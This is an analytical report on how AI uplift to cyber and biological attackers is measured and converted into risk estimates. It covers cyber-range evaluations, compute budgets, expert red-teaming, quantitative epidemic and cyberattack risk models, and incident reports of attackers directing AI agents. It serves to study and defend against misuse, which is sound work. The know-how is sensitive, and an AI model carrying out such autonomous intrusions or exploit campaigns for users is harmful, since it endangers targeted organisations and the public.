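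RAND reached a very different conclusion by the following spring. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared humans with AI agents, models that use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Better models are part of the reason, but the comparison also changed, because earlier participants had to carry out the attack with AI's help, whereas an agent can carry it out for the user.

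Skill may still matter when people supervise AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained much from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The contest was not a randomized controlled trial, and the figures come from Hack The Box, which ran it. Still, the results conflict with the common assumption that AI helps the least skilled most.

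### When the model attacks alone

In most of its cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the model work alone. It grades short tasks by how much experience a person would normally need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks tasks from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert (more than ten years of experience). The apprentice and practitioner levels correspond to the same years of experience as in Goemans and colleagues' tiers. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

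Each short task tests one skill, but an attacker has to combine many skills. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average.

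AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. The same Mythos version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six could be luck. The broader trend is clearer because it does not depend on one pair of results. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing all 32 steps.

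The ranges are easier to attack than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, which no one is defending, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and others, reports some results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. In a separate set of exercises, Astra always succeeded at simulated network attacks but evaded detection only 52% of the time, about the same as Sol. A test without defenders would not have measured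 how well Astra evades detection.

### How the computing budget changes the result

All these scores are affected by how much computing testers allow, which they usually limit in tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million and found that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only with the higher limit. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

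Longer attacks need more tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million. In the same research, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million let the most capable models complete longer tasks. The length they could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14. AISI still uses the smaller limit in one series of tests so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

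A test that gives a model one low-cost attempt does not represent even the weakest attacker in RAND's scheme, an amateur with up to $1,000. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so this amateur could afford about a hundred average runs. A full attempt at the range with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so the same amateur could pay for 11. If a model at that price had a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 11 attempts would be 98%. As with Magic's imagined attacker, this calculation fits practice on a private copy better than a live attack.

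Extra computing helps models more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of problems and found large gains in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model can't check a laboratory procedure that way unless someone carries it out. Money spent on computing is therefore a better substitute for skill in a cyberattack than in biology, and testers have more reason to worry about tight computing limits when they test for cyberattacks.

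### What a model's success says about a person

A model's success on its own suggests what people could achieve by handing it the job, and is most informative about those with the least skill. The same test result can mean different uplift for different attackers. Someone who could not have completed any of the 32 steps would owe nearly the whole result to the model. An expert who could have done the attack in 20 hours would mainly save time, and perhaps attack more targets.

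A person using the model could do worse or better than this result. AISI's staff built the software around the model, connected it to the network and told it what to attack, and a novice might do some of this badly. A skilled hacker might do better than the model alone by helping when it gets stuck, as the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary computer systems in "Cooling Tower". In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI usually scored lower than the best model by itself, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 28% and the best model scored 21%.

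The tests also leave out much of what a criminal has to do, including choosing a victim, getting in, collecting the money and avoiding arrest. A criminal also needs access to the model, and when AISI tested Mythos Preview, few people outside Anthropic's chosen partners had it. Limited access may not offer protection for long, since AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in its cyber tests. A closed model's results may therefore indicate what an amateur will soon be able to run at home.

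### Expert teams and states

Developers can't run a trial on a state weapons programme. No state would take part, and no responsible company would ask two teams of leading biologists, one with AI and one without, to design a new weapon. Even a harmless substitute task would occupy scarce specialists for months or years.

Trials with individual scientists are possible but uncommon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an early OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, in which GPT-4 produced at most a small, statistically insignificant gain on written tasks. The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. It also describes junior researchers who edited genes successfully with the help of an AI planning system, but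 this demonstration had no comparison group working without it. Trained people working outside their speciality, called sub-experts in the biosecurity schemes, may therefore gain the most from AI, but there is less evidence from controlled studies about them than about novices.

For the strongest attackers, developers rely on indirect evidence. They compare models with experts on written questions and computing tasks, and they pay specialists to work with a model and judge it, which is called expert red-teaming. Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy, says these specialists may look at how well a model plans new experiments, tells good ideas from bad ones or serves as a laboratory assistant. Their judgment depends heavily on who they are and what resources they have.

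Anthropic used such evidence to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and, in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programmes. The specialists' work suggested that it could multiply a researcher's efforts but not produce truly novel insights. Anthropic added that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to give a clear answer about the next threshold with its current methods.

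The caution made sense under the older threshold, because a tool that multiplies effort might substantially speed up a state's existing work without adding new ideas. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic applied the rewritten threshold for new weapons and judged the model to be below it. A lack of novel insights is a strong reason to place a model below the new threshold, but it had little relevance to the old one. That finding could therefore have left Anthropic unable to rule out the danger in February but able to do so in September, so the two verdicts can't show that the newer model would be less useful to a state.

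A test with a small group of specialists also can't rule out much. Suppose ten of them work with a model and none receives the kind of help that would replace a world-leading colleague. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with the model giving such help to up to 26% of specialists. Lowering that limit below 1% would require testing about 300 specialists and seeing no such help, and according to Anthropic's policy, there are a few hundred such people in the world. The main argument therefore has to rest on the reasons the model failed, such as a repeated mistake that more time or money would not fix.

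Written tests become less useful at this level too. Once a model scores twice as high as virologists on troubleshooting, a higher score is little evidence of whether it could do a rare specialist's job. AISI has a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the newest models complete its longest short-form tasks so reliably that AISI can't tell how much longer the tasks could be before the models failed. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that poor organisation held back past state programmes, none of these tests measures the main obstacle.

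*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that although states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a higher level, a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, since they have the staff and laboratories to use it.

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This claim is too broad when applied to novice attackers, because a large enough trial can put an upper limit on how much a particular model helps them with a particular task. It is nearly true for expert teams and states.

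## How do tiers turn a test result into an estimate of risk?

A trial can show that AI helps a certain class of people complete a task, but not how many of them would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful attack would do. In 2025 researchers published two detailed attempts to estimate these numbers, one for biological attacks by lone actors and one for cyberattacks.

### Six factors for a lone attacker

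Righetti models individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic with a known virus. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths. For this calculation he replaces his five classes of actor with three, based on education: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. For each class he multiplies six factors. Where the table has two values, the second is for actors with AI help.

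| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
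| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The attributes that usually make up a tier are spread across these factors. Righetti includes only people who could afford between $10,000 and $100,000 of equipment, and he assigns them to classes by education. The laboratory success rate accounts for time, because he assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so few of them last a year.

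Righetti based the laboratory success rates on sources whose estimates differ widely. Twelve experts consulted for the 2024 report by Rose and colleagues gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A larger survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. As a rough check, Righetti also used error rates from surgery and other skilled work to estimate success rates of about 0.02% and 13%. He settled on 1% and 20%.

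In the survey answers, 85% of the graduates' chance of success comes from people who keep going for at least six months, though most would-be attackers would have stopped by then. Righetti infers that AI would substantially raise the class's overall success rate only if it greatly sped up beginners in their first three to six months.

### Which class the risk comes from

For biology PhDs before AI help, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 0.20, or about 0.12%. The same calculation gives these results for the other classes.

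| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance before | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Share of total | 70% | 23% | 8% | |
| Yearly chance after | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.4% |
| Share of total | 18% | 63% | 19% | |

AI help raises the total risk about eightfold and changes who the typical attacker is. Before AI help, biology PhDs account for more than two-thirds of the risk, though they make up less than 0.1% of the people counted. Afterwards, most of the risk comes from science graduates, even though the PhDs have become twice as dangerous. This matches the pattern in Sandberg and Nelson's model.

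The shift depends on Righetti's assumption that every class would cause an equally deadly epidemic. Some of his reviewers disagreed, and one thought biology PhDs could do a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as science graduates. Even if their attacks killed only ten times as many people on average, biology PhDs would still account for about 68% of expected deaths after AI help. A developer who focused on novices because of the table might then have chosen the wrong class.

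#### What the operational row means

Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make it a failure rate, but he treats it as a success rate in his detailed tables and appendix. He explains that he gave biology PhDs the higher figure because they can more easily pass off their work as legitimate, which makes sense only for a success rate.

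If the row were a failure rate, the total before AI help would still be 0.17%, so checking that total would not catch the mistake. But graduates would contribute more of it than biology PhDs, and the total after AI help would be 2.4%, much further from the 1.05% that Righetti reports.

His report also gives two figures for graduates and others, 33% in the summary and 26% in the detailed tables. Using 26% gives totals of 0.16% and 1.14%. The two figures probably differ because 26% is the median of his range and 33% is close to its mean.

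#### Why the simulation gives other totals

Righetti gives each factor a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. He reports a median, or middle result, of 0.15% a year before AI help and 1.05% after, slightly below the products of the rounded values.

The median differs from the simple product for two reasons. First, most of the ranges are lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and several of the rounded figures in the table are closer to the mean of the range than to its median, which makes the product too high. Second, the median of the total risk can be higher than the sum of the medians for each class, which makes the product too low. Suppose the risk from each of two classes is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. Each class has a median of 1, but the median of their sum is 10.1, because five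 of the nine combinations include at least one 10.

The ranges matter more than these small differences. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% before AI help and 0.15% to about 13% after. Both ranges use many of the same uncertain inputs, so the overlap between them doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Lopsided ranges have a larger effect on deaths. Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI help and 14,000 after. Almost every year would have none, but a very rare year could have millions. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per life. But 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, and cost-benefit analysis normally uses the mean. If his published ranges are treated as lognormal, the lopsided shape he often assumes, the baseline mean is above 10,000 deaths a year. Taking 2,000 as the long-run average would therefore underestimate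 the risk implied by Righetti's ranges.

### How much of the increase comes from the test

Righetti's AI scenario begins with two imagined test results. In the first, a three-month randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza. In the second, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges scores as satisfactory.

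The only number in the model that comes directly from the trial is the graduates' laboratory success rate, which rises from 1% to 11%. This change alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti then assumes that the same AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs and multiply that of the third class by ten, which raises the yearly chance to 0.81%. Finally, he doubles the share of graduates and others who would try, because people who expect to succeed may be more willing to start, and this brings the estimate to 1.4%. About a third of the increase therefore follows from the trial alone, and the rest depends on judgements about what else would change.

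The second test doesn't change the calculation. Righetti keeps the operational success rate the same because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people avoid operational mistakes, but it would also bring less able people to that stage, because anyone who gets through the laboratory work now is probably unusually skilled or determined.

The trial might not give a clear answer. Righetti specifies 100 participants. If half had AI and it raised the chance of success from 1% to 11%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices had a margin of error wide enough to include a rise of just over ten percentage points, although its tasks differed from Righetti's.

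He also considers a second scenario, in which AI can also help design a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays the same, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the deaths from an epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. He estimates a 1.3% yearly chance of an epidemic and 52,000 expected deaths. In the first scenario AI mostly widens access, while in the second it also raises the maximum harm. The added design help barely changes how often an epidemic happens but nearly quadruples the expected deaths, so an assessment that counted only successful attacks would miss most of the increase in harm.

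### The share who would try

No test of an AI model measures how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti considers estimates of this number one of the weakest parts of the evidence, and his own estimate for biology PhDs ranges from 0.03 to 3 people per million each year.

That range affects the factor by which AI help multiplies the total risk, as well as the total itself. The factor is about 18 at the bottom of the range, where biology PhDs contribute little risk without AI, and about 3 at the top, where they account for most of the risk. The same trial result could therefore justify very different levels of alarm, depending on a number about experts that a trial with novices cannot measure.

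To estimate willingness, Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with better-recorded kinds of violence. One comparison, with plots against US presidents, seems to contain a mistake. His appendix counts 32 plots since the Second World War and calculates a rate of one per 400 million adults a year, or 0.0025 per million. His main text instead gives 32 per 400 million, which he rounds to 0.1 per million. The appendix figure is correct for the 175 million adults he assumes, so the main text's figure is more than thirty times too high.

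The effect on his final estimate is unclear. He chose 0.03 per million for graduates after weighing several kinds of evidence. One was that in thirty years there were about two cases of attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon, which he took to imply 0.01 per million. The corrected figure would support a lower estimate. But public records leave out plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Some experts he spoke to thought the true number of people in the United States who intend to use ricin, a poison, was more than thirty times the public count.

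### What other forecasters thought

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed a draft of the model and entered their own values. Their median estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.1% before AI help and 0.6% after, and their estimates of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti's figures for the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15% and 1.05%.

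The experts differed from Righetti most on how many people AI would make capable. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts also disagreed strongly with each other, which the medians don't show. For some factors, one expert's whole range was above another's. They had all read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which may have kept their numbers closer to his.

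The larger survey gives a less anchored comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written troubleshooting test described earlier.

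These figures describe a different event from Righetti's, although the numbers look close. The survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, ten times his minimum. It also included every human cause, including laboratory accidents and state attacks. The survey isn't fully independent of his model, because he used its answers as evidence for several factors.

The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the written test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the second result would be far more direct evidence of danger. The experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of many other abilities, or the difference may be noise in estimates of very small probabilities. Either way, the mismatch suggests that they had no settled rule for converting a test result into a risk.

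AI has already matched the virologists, years before most of these experts expected, but they wouldn't necessarily give 1.5% now. After seeing AI pass the test so early, they might decide that the risk is higher, or that the test is less demanding than it seemed.

In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these two measures could remove most of the added risk without making AI less capable.

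### Nine models of cyberattacks

The cyber models start from a narrower description of the attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the non-profit SaferAI, builds nine scenarios, each with a class of attacker from RAND's scale, a type of target and a form of attack. One covers ransomware attacks by OC3 groups, and another covers OC4 operations to disrupt infrastructure.

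Within a scenario, the researchers divide the attack into steps using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and estimate the chance of success at each step. They then calculate expected economic damage per year from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make four attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected damage is $80 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises to about $238 million. The risk almost triples even though no factor grows by more than half. A test that measured only the success rate would find a 50% increase.

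The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases and security companies' data. They then link the factors to an AI model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study that made this kind of link. Researchers showed security experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI could solve and asked how likely attackers with such an AI would be to complete a particular step.

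Nine security experts supplied the values for one of the nine scenarios. Each made estimates alone, discussed disagreements with the others and then estimated again. The researchers ran simulations using each expert's answers and pooled the results, so disagreement widened the final range instead of being averaged out. For the other scenarios, they had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

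The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If an attack already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make success at most two and a half times as likely, but the number of attackers has no similar limit. Another likely reason is that investigators can study how an attack worked more easily than they can count the people who might attempt one. Disagreement also grew as the tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

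The simulated experts came close to the human experts on probabilities, but they often gave lower estimates for quantities and were more confident. Most of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, so the published totals may be too low and the ranges too narrow. The two groups were compared on only one scenario, so it is hard to know whether the pattern holds in the others.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available at the time increased the estimated risk. All four factors contributed, and none was consistently the most important. The estimates rose further for an AI that could reliably solve every task in both collections. The method can't measure capability beyond that point, so two such models would receive the same estimate even if one were much better at real attacks.

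*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. The comparisons between factors are more useful. For example, a developer who learns that AI mainly increases the number of attempted attacks might limit how fast one customer can use a model. A developer worried about a particular step in an attack could block help with that step.

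*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same method to biology, building one scenario that could represent the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It predicts that language models will help mostly with the early and informational stages of an attack, and that laboratory automation will help with the physical ones. So far it has developed the scenario and the stages but only outlined the numerical estimates.

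### Attackers who respond to defences

Multiplying fixed probabilities works well for machines, because a valve doesn't become more likely to leak when engineers strengthen the pipe next to it. An attacker, however, can look for the weakest point and change plans when that point changes.

A US National Academies committee made this objection in 2008 when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use, much as engineers do for equipment failures. The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents who pursue goals and react to defences. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults.

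Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox developed the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a paper in *Risk Analysis*. They pointed out that an analyst's probabilities reflect the analyst's knowledge, but attackers act on their own. An attacker might even read a published assessment and avoid the targets it ranks as most likely to be attacked.

An invented example shows how large the error can be when analysts assume that attackers won't change routes. Attacks by route A succeed 40% of the time, and attacks by route B succeed 30% of the time. Analysts expect 80% of attackers to choose A, so the average success rate is 38%. A new defence then cuts A's success rate to 10%. If attackers keep choosing as before, the average falls to 14%, and the defence seems to have removed nearly two-thirds of the risk. If they all switch to B, the average falls only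 to 30%.

AI safeguards have the same weakness. A company that blocks dangerous requests may calculate how many attacks its own model no longer assists, but some of the users it blocks will move to a competitor's model or download an open one. The survey's fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is less affected, because it applies to a scenario in which AI companies in general adopt the safeguards and DNA suppliers have to screen orders. It could still be too optimistic if attackers switched to another kind of weapon, since the survey covered only epidemics.

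Righetti's model includes a simple form of adaptation. When AI makes success more likely, he doubles the share of graduates who try. He chose that doubling himself rather than deriving it from an account of what attackers want, and he suggests that later models could formally link willingness to the chance of success. The link matters because, in his calculations, raising both together increases expected deaths far more than raising either alone. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to about 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one per million leaves them below 33,000, but doing both takes them above 100,000.

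He cites both critiques and accepts that numbers alone are not enough. In response, he keeps the model simple, discusses the qualitative evidence beside each number and shows a range of expert opinion. He also published an online version where readers can substitute their own values. The SaferAI team similarly argues that experts can use specific numbers to find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when both sides only call a risk "high".

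This reply is persuasive for some uses. The calculation showed that one disputed number, the willingness of biology PhDs, can change the effect of AI help from a threefold to an eighteenfold increase, and a verbal description would probably have hidden that. Modelling attackers' choices would not remove the uncertainty, because analysts would have to guess their goals and knowledge. But transparency does not resolve the objection when a company wants to know how much a safeguard reduces risk, because that depends on how attackers would respond to it.

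The SaferAI team also points out that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment. Those industries mostly dealt with accidents, where no adversary was trying to make the estimates wrong, and they had failure records to check their estimates against. Cybersecurity also has records, so if a risk model predicts that AI will triple a certain kind of attack, investigators can look for the increase within a year or two, though they will miss some attacks.

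Biological estimates can't be checked this way. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.15%, the probability of a decade without one would be about 98.5%. At 1.05%, it would still be about 90%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be very weak evidence about which of Righetti's two estimates was closer to the truth.

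## Does AI make the tiers unreliable?

Righetti's risk model assigns biology PhDs and science graduates different chances of success, which makes sense only while education predicts ability. Every tier depends on a similar inference, because analysts can rarely observe what an attacker is able to do and instead estimate it from skill, staff, money and time. AI can now supply some of the skill and do some of the staff's work, so two people in the same tier may achieve very different things depending on which AI model they use.

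AI also makes it harder to infer an attacker's tier from the attack. Investigators used to take well-made malicious software as a sign of a skilled author, but an amateur with a good model may now be able to produce it. EternalBlue, a leaked state tool, caused the same problem in 2017, but only until system owners patched the one flaw it exploited. An AI model can help exploit many flaws, and its successor may help with more.

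### 832 banned accounts

The largest published body of evidence comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched 13,873 actions to techniques in ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap should have been much wider if skill still limited what attackers attempted.

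Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the actor, including how clear the bad intent is and how skilled the user seems. Another 35 reflect how much the model and the interface could contribute, and the last 30 reflect actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

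Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The best marker of a high score was lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

One account holder, a state-sponsored espionage group, reached the maximum of 100. Anthropic disrupted the group in November 2025, after it had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, fewer than some of the low-risk accounts, but stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little direction. A person still ordered the final removal of the data.

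### How much the sample can prove

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough recorded detail to analyse. It misses attackers who avoided detection, used another company's model or ran an open-weight one. If those attackers are mostly skilled, the study compares beginners with careless experts, and the real gap between beginners and experts could be wider than 16 against 20. Requiring enough detail may also have excluded beginners who tried one or two things and gave up.

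Another weakness of counting techniques is that the count includes only what people used the model for. A skilled hacker has little reason to ask for help with work they have already mastered, so the expert's 20 techniques may be a small part of what that person can do, while the beginner's 16 may be all the beginner can do.

Anthropic also did the scoring, and Claude graded each user's skill from the prompts and the tools they used. This grade can't cleanly separate the person's skill from the AI's. A beginner who had another model write the prompts might look like a professional. When the researchers removed the grade to check whether it was driving their results, the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This is reassuring about the skill grade but doesn't validate the rest of the scoring. They also say that lateral movement and similar techniques carry the most weight in the scoring,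 so the finding that these techniques distinguish high-risk accounts is partly a result of how the scoring was designed.

The rise from 33% to 56% is the study's most striking result, but also one of its least reliable. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. The score also includes the model's capacity to help, so it could go up when Anthropic releases a better model, even if the attackers have not changed. The size of the rise also depends on where the threshold for medium risk is set. If the scores followed a bell curve with an assumed standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would produce the whole rise. The attackers' methods changed much less. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, while the use of AI to look for accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9% and its use for phishing fell 8.6%.

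The study also does not measure uplift, since nobody knows what these people could have done without Claude. The researchers add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so a case still registers when one part is missing. Multiplication would give a score of zero to a case in which an inexperienced user produces a working attack tool by accident, because the user has no bad intent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result of this choice, a score does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

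The study supports the narrower conclusion that, among people caught misusing one company's models, the number of techniques someone uses is a poor guide to their skill. That is a problem for methods like the one Mateski and colleagues proposed in 2012, in which an analyst infers an attacker's level from the techniques used in an incident.

### The view from the victims' side

Google's evidence has different gaps, because much of it comes from Mandiant, its incident response business, which investigates break-ins after they happen. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Google's September 2026 report. In one case, an attacker who seemed to be after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign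 that stole thousands of login credentials, all in less than six hours.

The attacker may already have been capable, so this may not be a case of a weak actor performing above its tier, although Google compares the attack's scale with that of larger and better-resourced groups. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a group that had been compromising widely used software repositories since March and had written its own malware. ITPro and Help Net Security do not name the attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, the example shows a capable small group saving on staff rather than a beginner gaining skill.

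As of September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, but by November it had. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a system that was found on a server its operator had left exposed and was labelled a pilot in its configuration. The system studied newly released software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked organisations that had not installed them, without needing a person to approve each step.

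Attacking known flaws is Tier II work on the Defense Science Board's scale, so this system automates a low tier. Other evidence concerns Tier III, where attackers begin to discover new flaws. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that an attacker had a method of exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the method, and it had not seen such a case before. Attacks on unknown flaws also rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. However, IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* gives the 2026 average as only 11, so August may have been an unusual month, and the count doesn't separate out attackers who used AI.

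### What British intelligence expected

These events can be compared with forecasts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the centre estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over two years. It expected the least skilled class, which included opportunistic criminals and activists, to gain the most of the three in phishing and similar deception, though from a low base. In malicious software, it expected moderate gains for that class and minimal gains for organised crime groups and mid-ranking states. In lateral movement within a network, it expected minimal gains for the two stronger classes and none for the weakest.

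The forecast for lateral movement was too low for at least one strong attacker. The espionage group of November 2025 had Claude collect credentials inside a victim's cloud systems and use them to move further in. The evidence is less clear for weaker attackers. Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or moderate skill using AI in live operations as the year went on, but did not report how often they succeeded. Two-thirds of the banned accounts used Claude to write malicious software, an area where the Centre expected fairly small gains. This shows strong demand but not necessarily uplift, since people also ask for help with things they could do themselves.

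The Centre also expected only attackers with expertise, resources and good training data to make sophisticated use of AI. The November 2025 case fits the first two conditions but fits the third poorly, because the group used a commercial model that it had not needed to train.

In a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google's November discovery doesn't clearly contradict this. The system ran without a person, but it attacked known flaws that owners could already have fixed, which few analysts would call advanced. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because "advanced", like "well-resourced", is hard to test.

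### Who has gained more so far?

Looking back on 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that a growing underground market in AI tools had lowered the barrier for attackers with little skill or money. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the Australian computer scientist Craig Costello agrees that barriers are falling for ordinary criminals. But he thinks states keep their edge in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets.

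Small groups and states seem to have gained different things from AI. Most of the new activity consists of old methods, such as exploiting stolen passwords and unfixed flaws, used faster and against more victims. This helps small groups more than states, because small groups never had the staff to attack hundreds of organisations at once and states did. But a state-sponsored group ran the most serious operation in Anthropic's data, and several other state-linked groups have tried to build their own automated attack systems.

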